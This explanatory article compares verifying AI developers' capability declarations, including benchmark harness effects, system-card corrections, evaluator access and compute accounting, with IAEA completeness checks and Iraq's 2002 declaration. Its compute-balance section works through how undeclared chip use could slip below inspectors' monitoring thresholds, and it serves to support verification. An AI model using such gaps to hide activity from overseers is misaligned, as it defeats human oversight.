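# Verifying Declared AI Capabilities and Judging Partial Disclosures

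## Declarations, inspectors and what it means to verify a capability

Verifying a declared capability means checking, from outside, what an AI developer, or in principle a government, says its AI system can do. Much of the vocabulary comes from arms control, where states give inspectors lists of their weapons, materials and factories, and the inspectors try to find out whether the lists are accurate and complete. With AI, the statement is usually about a test result or a level of danger, and the inspector is often a small non-profit.

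OpenAI made a typical declaration in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of its new model, when it wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation built it and keeps some of the games private.

To check the claim, an outsider would need at least the model and the games. ARC Prize had both. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% with a standard harness (the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test) and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. The second harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The 99.9% is accurate, but it would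 be misleading to read it as a fact about the model alone. OpenAI mentioned its harness in a footnote and noted that its scores are the best at any "effort", the setting for how long a model reasons, but gave no margin of error.

Developers also declare that a model stays below a dangerous level. In July 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not the more serious "CB-2" capabilities. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests at release.

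Claims of this second kind are harder to check. One good run proves that a model can do something, but a bad run may only mean that the testers were poor at elicitation, which is getting a model to show its full ability. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out. Their example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, where 60% is the level of science undergraduates. Because the test is easier than the real work, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of expert skill and calls for more testing.

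### The basic terms

A *declaration* is a statement the inspected party makes about what it has, does or can do, to someone entitled or invited to check it. A *declared capability* is a claim that a named AI system reaches a stated level on a stated task under stated conditions. The *inspector* is whoever checks the declaration. In the Astra case, the inspector was ARC Prize.

*Supporting evidence* means the documents, testimony, logs or physical traces that let an inspector test a declared statement. Who wrote them matters a good deal. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's own signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four. The signature authenticates the three entries but provides no evidence about the fourth email.

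That log could be *correct* (what the party declared is true) but not *complete* (the party left out nothing that it had to declare). The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations for both, though some states have disputed its right to check for completeness. Correctness can fail in mundane ways. In the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series. It then corrected the card to say that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles. The scores came from a separate set that the model had not trained on.

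A *partial disclosure* gives only some of the required or relevant information. For example, a developer might publish a biology score but withhold the questions because they could help someone build a weapon. A developer might also report results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards. A *repetitive declaration* consists largely of material already submitted, such as last year's system card given in answer to questions about a new model. The best-known historical case is Iraq's declaration to UN inspectors in December 2002.

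### The parts of a checkable claim

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy the agent has to meet, the actions and period covered, the records to be used (which must be obtainable, with their writers identified), and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A short proof shows why the third verdict is needed. Suppose two histories would leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong for one of the histories.

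The same reasoning applies to declared capabilities. Here is an invented declaration with all its parts:

> Heron 2, build of 14 March, tried to repair all 200 software faults in an unpublished set. Its harness gave it a command line but no internet connection. It had one attempt at each fault and could use 2 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A fault counted as repaired if the program then passed every hidden test. Heron 2 repaired 122 faults, or 61% (95% confidence interval 54% to 68%). It can therefore repair most faults of this kind without human help.

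Removing any one part leaves at least two possibilities that the inspector cannot tell apart.

| Part left out | What the inspector can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether a rerun that scores 40% refutes the claim or tested a different build |
| Task set | Whether Heron 2 solved unfamiliar faults or ones it had met in training |
| Harness and tools | Whether it worked out the repairs or found them online |
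| Computing budget | Whether a failed rerun at 200,000 tokens shows a false claim or a model cut off too early |
| Number of attempts | Whether it solves 61% of tasks at the first try or needs several |
| Scoring rule | Whether "solved" means that the program works or that a grader liked the look of it |
| Uncertainty of the result | Whether 56% on a rerun is a contradiction or ordinary luck |
| Conclusion drawn | Whether the developer is claiming skill at these repairs or at software engineering in general |

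If Heron 2 had a chance *p* of solving any task on each try, its chance of solving it within four tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. This equals 61% when *p* is only about 21%, so "61%" could describe a model that usually succeeds on the first try or one that usually fails on it.

An inspector also cannot use the formula to convert one figure into the other, because tasks differ in difficulty. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reported that its older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the four-attempt figure would have been about 96%. The developer therefore has to declare the number of attempts.

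The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of tasks. If Heron 2 had solved 12 of 20 tasks, its score would have been nearly the same, but the interval would have run from roughly 39% to 81% and would not have supported the word "most" in the conclusion.

These choices greatly affect scores in real declarations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games in two harnesses. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI's researchers retained the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the harness that gives its models higher scores, but it is right that a benchmark measures the model together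 with its settings.

Comparisons go wrong for the same reason. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had also printed the comparison without the caveat.

Computing budget also affects scores, at least in some harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. In the other harness, it never fell below 96.7%, even with the effort set to "none". Developers do not always report the budget correctly. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". An outsider who had tried to reproduce that section's result from the first version would have used the wrong token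 budget.

An ordinary customer may be unable to check a claim if the developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test without the released product's safeguards. The released version refuses to write such attacks, so a customer who repeated the test would get refusals, which would neither confirm nor refute the score.

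Scoring rules cause a subtler problem. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true because the score also depends on how many moves a player needs.

Developers most often overreach in their conclusions. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. They apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about scientific questions in general needs further evidence, and the score gives little support to a claim about general reasoning. ARC Prize was similarly cautious about Astra's result, calling it a milestone but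 declining to claim that the model has human-level general intelligence.

McCaslin and colleagues would add a comparison point, usually human performance. One of Zhao's examples shows why a score is hard to interpret without one. A set of rules for spotting AI agents with excessive permissions scores 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but flagging every agent scores 0.601.

### Publishing, access and judgements of risk

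*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. People often credit a developer with verification when it has done something else.

Transparency, meaning publication, helps an inspector but does not replace the checking. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can fully meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", because the standard covers only the reporting. Checking is also possible without full publication. Where details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, which then adds its own statement to the report.

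In November 2026 OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see material such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is far more access than most evaluators have had. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to the narrow scope of each assignment and to the assessors' lack of access to internal chat. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

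Even an assessor with unlimited access verifies nothing until they test a particular claim and report the result. Some claims need little access to verify. For example, ARC Prize confirmed the 99.9% figure even though it could not see the hidden reasoning that its second harness preserved.

Risk assessment means judging whether a capability is acceptable, given the safeguards and the likely users. OpenAI declared that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety policy, and released the model with restrictions. An inspector could confirm every cyber score behind that declaration and still think the release was a mistake. Claims about danger thresholds tend to blur the line between verifying a capability and assessing its risk. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 rests partly on test results and partly on its judgement of what those results mean for weapons-making,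 and an inspector could check only the results by simply rerunning the tests.

Verification also comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. They regard the lowest level, at which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, as the best of current practice. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, including the highest, at which the auditor could rule out significant deception.

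### Who declares and who checks in late 2026

Developers make most of the declarations, to the public through system cards and to regulators under a few new disclosure laws. They also do much of the testing themselves, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

The outside checkers are mainly non-profit evaluators and two state institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Developers set the terms of the evaluators' work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with Astra, got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. Under a voluntary standard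 that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation, and the large American developers' September promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator is voluntary.

States do not yet verify one another's AI capabilities. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how they could. A "prover" would run its computations on hardware that records a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, and a "verifier" would later test that data in a jointly supervised data centre, without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried a simpler version with the UK institute and Anthropic, using secure hardware already on the market. Harack thinks this hardware is good enough for commercial models but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

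## Correct declarations and complete declarations

Suppose a government lists three buildings that hold nuclear material, and inspectors weigh every container in all three and find that every weight matches the list. The weights would also match if the government had a fourth building it had never mentioned, and more careful inspection of the three would not reveal it. In Zhao's terms, the claim that there is no fourth building is undecidable from those measurements, so the inspectors need evidence from outside the list.

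Inspectors can show that the list is incomplete by finding one hidden building, but no single observation can show that it is complete. They can only look where a hidden activity would probably leave traces, and grow more confident in the list as they find none.

### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned this through failure in 1991. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons sign "comprehensive safeguards agreements", which require them to declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none of it goes into weapons. Each country's initial report must list all of this material.

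Richard Hooper, a former IAEA official, described the old method in a 2003 IAEA bulletin article. Inspectors first verified that the initial report was correct. They then went from site to site doing material accountancy, comparing the material recorded in the books with what they measured, much as in a bank audit. The method depended on a tacit assumption that the initial report was complete.

Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspectors looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, especially research reactors. They did not look for undeclared material anywhere else in the country.

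In 1991, the IAEA discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. That December, Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told its board that no inspectorate could search an entire country blindly. To find what a state was hiding, inspectors needed information about where to look, including from the press and other governments' intelligence services. He accepted that some sources might have ulterior motives, but thought refusing the information would be a worse mistake.

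At the end of 1993, the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which Hooper managed. Some of its measures needed no new legal authority, the most important being to evaluate each country as a whole instead of judging every facility separately. Others needed states' agreement and became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol makes a much broader declaration. It covers the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also collect environmental samples outside the declared locations, for example with swabs that pick up tiny traces of uranium or plutonium.

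### Hooper's nine findings

Hooper gives separate lists of what the IAEA must establish for correctness and for completeness. The correctness list is mostly about individual facilities. The stocks and flows of material and the design and operation of each plant have to match the declaration. The operator's accounts and measuring equipment have to meet standards, and any anomalies need an explanation.

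Most of the nine findings on the completeness list concern the country as a whole. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of something that would cast doubt on each finding.

| What the IAEA has to find | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| The declared nuclear programme, present and planned, is internally consistent | The state is building a fuel factory but plans no reactor that could use the fuel |
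| Activities and materials at declared sites are the declared ones | A swab from a laboratory that declared only natural uranium contains enriched uranium |
| Production, imports and stocks of nuclear material fit the declared programme's use of it | The mines produce more uranium than the reactors and stockpiles can account for |
| Imports of specified equipment and non-nuclear materials fit the declared programme | The state buys centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment |
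| Closed facilities are in the condition declared | A "closed" plant is still giving off heat |
| Nuclear research broadly fits the declared plans | Scientists are working on plutonium extraction, which appears in no plan |
| The programme, research and related manufacturing fit all other information available | A trade journal describes a factory missing from the declaration |
| The IAEA has identified and evaluated every plausible route to weapons material, including misuse of declared facilities | Nobody has asked whether a research reactor could make plutonium between inspections |
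| The IAEA has resolved every inconsistency or question of significant concern | The state still has not explained the swab |

The first seven findings all come from comparing two things that ought to agree. These comparisons work only if the hidden activity affects something inspectors can see, such as imports, waste or scientific papers. A programme that used only domestic equipment and unpublished research would pass several of them. The eighth finding is therefore especially important, because inspectors reach it by considering what a cheating government might do and then what evidence that would leave. Without it, they would tend to look where they already had information.

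The list also calls for a lot of judgement, because it uses words such as "plausible", "generally consistent" and "significant" without defining them numerically. The IAEA tries to make these judgements more rigorous through State Evaluation Reports, which senior managers review and staff formally update each year. According to Hooper, these reports were the first systematic record of how the safeguards department reached its conclusions.

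A finding of completeness also changes how inspectors check correctness. Plutonium inside used reactor fuel can't be used in a weapon until someone extracts it in a reprocessing plant. Inspectors used to assume that a state might have a hidden plant ready, so they aimed to detect any removal of used fuel within three months. Once they are satisfied that no such plant exists, they can extend the target to a year. For mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium mixed with uranium, the target goes from one month to three. The target does not change for material already in weapons-usable form.

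### South Africa and North Korea

In September 1991, the IAEA's member states asked it to verify both the correctness and the completeness of South Africa's inventory. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, so the inspectors also had to audit its disarmament. They examined the operating histories of its facilities and compared the declared sites and amounts of material with everything else they knew. They had to resolve any inconsistencies they found.

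Hooper says this process was long and difficult but eventually succeeded, and he gives much of the credit to South Africa's cooperation. A state must hand over existing operating records that bear on whether its present declaration is complete. But inspectors may also need to talk to people or visit places that the state has no legal duty to make available. Hooper thinks inspectors cannot deal with the completeness problem effectively without the state's close cooperation.

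North Korea also cooperated well at first, but this quickly changed as problems surfaced. IAEA inspectors found data that did not fit North Korea's initial report. The dispute was about reprocessing, which produces radioactive waste. Samples of the waste can help inspectors work out whether a plant has extracted more plutonium than its operator admits.

Satellite images from a member state showed two undeclared sites where the IAEA believed nuclear waste was stored. The agency wanted to sample the waste to find out whether there had been undeclared reprocessing, and how much. It did not claim that North Korea was hiding plutonium there. In February 1993, the IAEA's board called access to the sites "essential and urgent", but North Korea did not grant it. On 1 April, the board found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted, and decided to report North Korea to the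 UN Security Council.

Ten years later, the IAEA still could not determine whether the initial report was complete. Inspection data had shown that something was wrong with it, but without the waste samples, the agency could not say how much plutonium the report had left out.

Hooper's account shows that a long and difficult check can still succeed when the state keeps cooperating. The contrast with South Africa does not show that cooperation proves honesty, because a government with little to hide finds it easier to cooperate, and the account does not separate the two effects.

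### The dispute over authority

The argument about whether the IAEA may check completeness intensified in 2012 over the "state-level concept", the IAEA's name for evaluating a country as a whole and tailoring inspections to it. Russia led the challenge, which surprised Rockwood because Russia had supported the early reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement of its own.

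The critics worried that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about countries. They also asked what counted as relevant information, and whether the agency's staff could adopt the approach without the board's approval. A few argued that the duty to verify completeness comes only from the Additional Protocol. On this view, a country that had not accepted the protocol would have to let inspectors check its list, but would not have to let them look for anything missing from it.

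Rockwood's reply starts with the text on which all comprehensive agreements are based, which gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The governments negotiating that text in 1970–71 considered and rejected a proposal that inspections should "be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". The board also asked for completeness checks in South Africa and North Korea several years before the protocol existed.

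Rockwood answers some critics who dismissed those decisions as specific to the two countries by pointing out that the two agreements are substantively identical, as all comprehensive agreements are. She says a protocol was still needed because the agreements gave the IAEA the right to check completeness but few tools for doing so. The main tool was the special inspection, which the IAEA requested in North Korea and did not get. The protocol gives the IAEA broader access as a matter of routine.

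The critics also argued that nobody can prove a negative. Blix had already conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. Rockwood responds that inspectors can still look for signs of hidden activity and draw conclusions from finding none. In 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative in Iraq but was highly confident that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA turned out to be right, which is encouraging, but the case is not typical because Security Council resolutions had given inspectors far more authority in Iraq than they have elsewhere.

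The last objection was that inspectors were allowed to follow up signs of undeclared activity but not to go looking for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, because people who do not look are unlikely to find anything. She recalls Blix's joke about a man who searches for his key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there, although he lost it somewhere else.

Rockwood was defending an institution she had served for 28 years, but her argument from the text and its drafting history is strong. It answers only part of what the critics were asking, though, because an agency that has the right to judge completeness can still judge it subjectively, and Hooper's list leaves plenty of room for subjective judgment.

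### How many declarations the IAEA accepts as complete

When the IAEA is satisfied that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. If it has confirmed only that they are correct, it says that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. As a matter of policy, it does not draw the broader conclusion for a state without an Additional Protocol, even though it looks for signs of undeclared activity in every state with a comprehensive agreement.

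El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual statement, gives the latest figures, for 2025. They cover the 182 states where the agency applied safeguards under comprehensive agreements.

| Position in 2025 | What the IAEA concluded | States |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation of completeness finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
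| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| No Additional Protocol in force | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
| Original version of the "small quantities protocol" | No conclusion | 11 |

These rows add up to 181. The remaining state appears to be Iran, which the report treats separately.

The IAEA therefore vouched for completeness in about two states out of five. That does not make the other states suspects, because the agency had not finished evaluating whether 63 of them had undeclared material. The number of broader conclusions has barely risen, from 74 for 2023 to 75 for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

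The 11 states without a conclusion illustrate another problem. A small quantities protocol suspends most inspection rules for states that say they have little or no nuclear material. Hooper notes that correctness and completeness are the same thing for such a state. Its declaration that it has almost nothing is correct only if it has left nothing out. But the protocol's original text also suspends the duty to submit an initial report of all nuclear material, as the IAEA pointed out when explaining why it struggles to draw conclusions about these states. The board approved a stricter text in 2005, and states have been switching to it since.

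Inspectors can also lose the ability to confirm what a state has already declared, as happened in Iran. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in June 2026 that Iran had kept inspectors out of its enrichment-related sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan for a year. Their statement, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), said the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency had once verified much of what Iran declared, but an old measurement is weak evidence of where the uranium is now. The IAEA has since reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

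### Declared and undeclared computing

Training and running large AI models takes a great many specialised chips, so inspectors could account for computing power in roughly the way that the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how states might check one another's compliance with rules on AI. It deals with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

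They divide the problem into four parts. For *declared* uses of computing power, inspectors would verify that:

- the developer produced its models, and those models' outputs, in the way it claims
- the test results are right, or more generally the models, data and code have the required properties

To rule out *undeclared* uses, they would verify that:

- the declared work accounts for all the computing done in known AI data centres
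- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules

The first pair is about correctness and the second about completeness. An inspector could test the declared score by rerunning Heron 2, the invented model from earlier, on its 200 software faults. That test would not detect a Heron 3 that the developer had trained and never mentioned, so the inspector would also have to look for computing that the declaration does not explain.

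Baker and colleagues propose six sources of assurance, which they call layers. One uses security features built into the chips, such as logs of what a chip has run. Two use separate devices, which either intercept data passing between chips or measure physical quantities such as power consumption. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Satellite images and public information could supplement them.

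These correspond fairly well to the IAEA's sources. Hooper lists information from the state, information that inspectors generate, and information from open sources and third parties. For AI, the developer's declaration would be the first kind, and readings from a power meter the inspectors control would be the second. A whistleblower or another country's intelligence service could provide the third.

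Many of Hooper's findings also have counterparts in AI. A developer's chip purchases should fit the data centres it has declared, and the electricity those centres use should fit the declared work. Chips it says it has retired should not be running. Its published research should not depend on experiments too large for its declared computing. A small company that declares it has no advanced models is in the same position as a state with a small quantities protocol, because its declaration is correct only if it is complete.

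Hidden data centres are the hardest part of verifying a declaration. A power meter measures only the building it is installed in, just as the accounts of three nuclear sites cannot reveal a fourth. The layers that rely on people could help, and whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. But their value depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

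Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer, which states might eventually build, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would provide useful redundancy. They admit that the chip-based and device-based layers can probably be circumvented until there is substantial further research, and that much of the technology does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

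A perfect account of computing power could show that a developer has declared every large model, but not that it has declared everything each model can do. All the computing power could be accounted for even if nobody had tested Heron 2 for skill at designing computer viruses. Finding out whether Heron 2 has that skill requires testing it.

### A computing balance

An invented example shows what this sort of accounting can and cannot reveal. Heron 2's developer has one data centre with 10,000 chips and declares how it used them over 30 days. If each chip was available around the clock, the total was:

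> 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 7.2 million chip-hours

The developer declares 6.5 million: 5 million for a training run, 1.1 million for serving customers and 0.4 million for tests. That leaves 0.7 million, or nearly 10%, unexplained.

To judge how much that matters, the inspector converts it into arithmetic operations. Suppose that each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which would be 40% of a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so:

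> 700,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

There may be an innocent explanation. The gap would result if every chip stood idle for 70 hours, which breakdowns, maintenance and waiting between jobs could plausibly cause. It would also result if about 970 chips did undeclared work all month. The total alone is not enough to tell which happened, but other records might be. The inspector could ask for the maintenance log and the power readings, since idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones.

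If the work was real, the gap is large enough to hide a complete training run for a medium-sized model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of text. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²), or just under 10²⁴ operations.

It could more easily hide extra training for a model that already exists. Teaching Heron 2 a specialised and dangerous skill might take a small fraction of the gap, so an inspector concerned about that could not ignore even a much smaller gap.

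The developer could also have used the time to run a finished model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 10²⁴ operations would let a model with 100 billion parameters generate up to 5 trillion tokens. At the 2 million tokens that Heron 2 could use on each software fault, that is enough for 2.5 million attempts. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but the amount of undeclared activity would still be large.

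The gap is too small to hold a very large training run. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶, a hundred times the gap. Even if the developer had secretly used the entire data centre for the whole month, it could have performed only about 10²⁵ operations.

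Those limits hold for one month. If the same gap appeared ten months in a row, it would add up to 10²⁵ operations, so an inspector should keep a running total. The total also helps reveal gaps too small to distinguish from measurement error in a single month.

If random errors in the monthly balance have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 3% (216,000 chip-hours), a developer that secretly used 200,000 chip-hours in one month would probably escape notice. If it did so every month for a year, the secret use would total 2.4 million chip-hours. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so the typical error in the yearly total would be larger than the monthly error only by a factor of the square root of 12, or about 750,000 chip-hours. The secret use would be more than three times that. Checking the yearly total would not work if the meters were always wrong in the same direction, because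 those errors would add up as steadily as the secret use.

A balance with no gap could still be misleading. The training run declared at 5 million chip-hours might have needed only 4 million, and the developer could have used the other million, which is more than the 0.7 million in the visible gap, for something else. To catch this, the inspector would have to know how much computing the declared run required, perhaps by repeating parts of it. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems that bear on this check, estimating how efficiently a job could have run and detecting code or data designed to fool partial reruns.

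The balance also covers only the data centre that the developer declared. If the developer had another 1,000 chips in a rented warehouse, those chips could do about 10²⁴ operations a month without changing any figure in the account.

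## How inspectors used Iraq's repetitive declaration of 2002

In December 2002, Iraq gave UN inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages, most of which it had submitted before. Iraq maintained that it had no weapons of mass destruction but offered almost no new evidence. The inspectors could neither confirm nor refute the claim. They still found much to investigate in Iraq's disclosures, including data that led them to destroy dozens of missiles.

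### The "full, final and complete" declarations

The Security Council's ceasefire resolution after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and any missiles with a range above 150 km, and then to let inspectors destroy them. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Over the next seven years, Iraq submitted a series of declarations it called "full, final and complete".

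Charles Duelfer, who later led the American search for Iraq's weapons, describes an offer Iraq made in 1995 in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). The senior Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz told UNSCOM's chairman that if UNSCOM reported favourably on missiles and chemical weapons, Iraq would "satisfy" him on biological ones. UNSCOM's report was favourable enough, and Iraq partly admitted to having made biological weapons. A few weeks later Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had managed the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then had to reveal that it had been withholding information.

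Iraq also said it had destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991. Inspectors had not watched the destruction, so they had to reconstruct what had happened from records, witnesses and debris. They tried to subtract what Iraq had used or destroyed from what it had made or imported, and called the difference "unaccounted for".

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the government, reported in *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) that Iraq had made at least 8,500 litres of anthrax and nearly 3,900 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly mustard gas. It added that when the inspectors left in 1998, they could not account for up to 360 tonnes of chemical agent, 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for it and more than 30,000 special munitions. They also could not account for enough growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, to make over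 three times the declared amount of anthrax.

Two reports from early 1999, one by UNSCOM and one known as the Amorim report, listed the open questions. Neither concluded that Iraq still had weapons or ruled out the possibility.

Nearly four years without inspections followed. In November 2002, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which demanded a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration". Inspectors returned later that month. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, led by former IAEA Director General Hans Blix, covered everything except nuclear weapons.

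### How Blix sorted the declaration

Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December, and Blix briefed the Security Council about it on 19 December. His analysts had spent much of that time preparing a working version for Council members, so he called his comments provisional.

Hans Blix did not present a formal method, but his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002) sort the declaration's contents in a way other inspectors could copy. The right-hand column below gives the follow-up he announced or implied.

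| What Blix found | Main example | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had submitted it before | The biological part, a reorganised version of a 1997 declaration | Compare it with the original |
| It was new | Missile projects since 1998 | Investigate the projects on the ground |
| Iraq had submitted it before but now left it out | A table of growth-media imports | Ask Iraq to explain the omission |
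| It conflicted with other evidence | The amount of anthrax Iraq made and destroyed | Ask for an explanation and further evidence |
| Nothing contradicted it, but little or nothing supported it | 550 mustard-gas shells that Iraq said it had lost | Ask for documents, witnesses or physical remains |

The chemical and missile parts were also based on declarations from 1996. According to the JIC's annex, the biological part kept the typing errors of the 1997 version. The JIC had intelligence that Iraq meant to overload the inspectors with information. If that was the plan, it partly failed, because old text is easy to check for changes. By 9 January, when Blix gave his next *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (2003), his staff had found several places where Iraq's numbers differed from those it had given earlier.

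Comparison also revealed that the growth-media table was missing. Iraq had given the table, which showed an import of about 650 kg, to the Amorim panel in February 1999. In December 2002, Iraq resubmitted the same document without it. Blix at first said only that Iraq needed to explain this. In his update to the Security Council on 27 January 2003, he added that the pages had been renumbered, so the omission appeared deliberate. The media could have produced about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, more than half of the total Iraq had declared. Iraq's foreign minister wrote that Iraq had declared all its imports of growth media, but Blix replied that this was not evidence.

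Some repeated material had become more relevant since Iraq first submitted it. Iraq had already disclosed that it made a short-range rocket from 81 mm aluminium tubes. By late 2002, there were prominent reports that Iraq was importing such tubes, and the JIC's annex noted that tubes Iraq had tried to buy might be suitable for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Blix drew no conclusion about the tubes, but the old disclosure gave inspectors another explanation to test, that the tubes were for rockets.

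The new material was mostly about activities that Iraq said were legal. Iraq declared several missile projects, including an engine that burned liquid oxygen and ethanol. It also disclosed that it had repaired equipment that UNSCOM had destroyed and installed it in a civilian chemical plant, where inspectors then examined it. On weapons, Iraq further explained what had become of the ingredients for its chemical agents. Blix thought this might help inspectors understand the matter, although it did not settle it.

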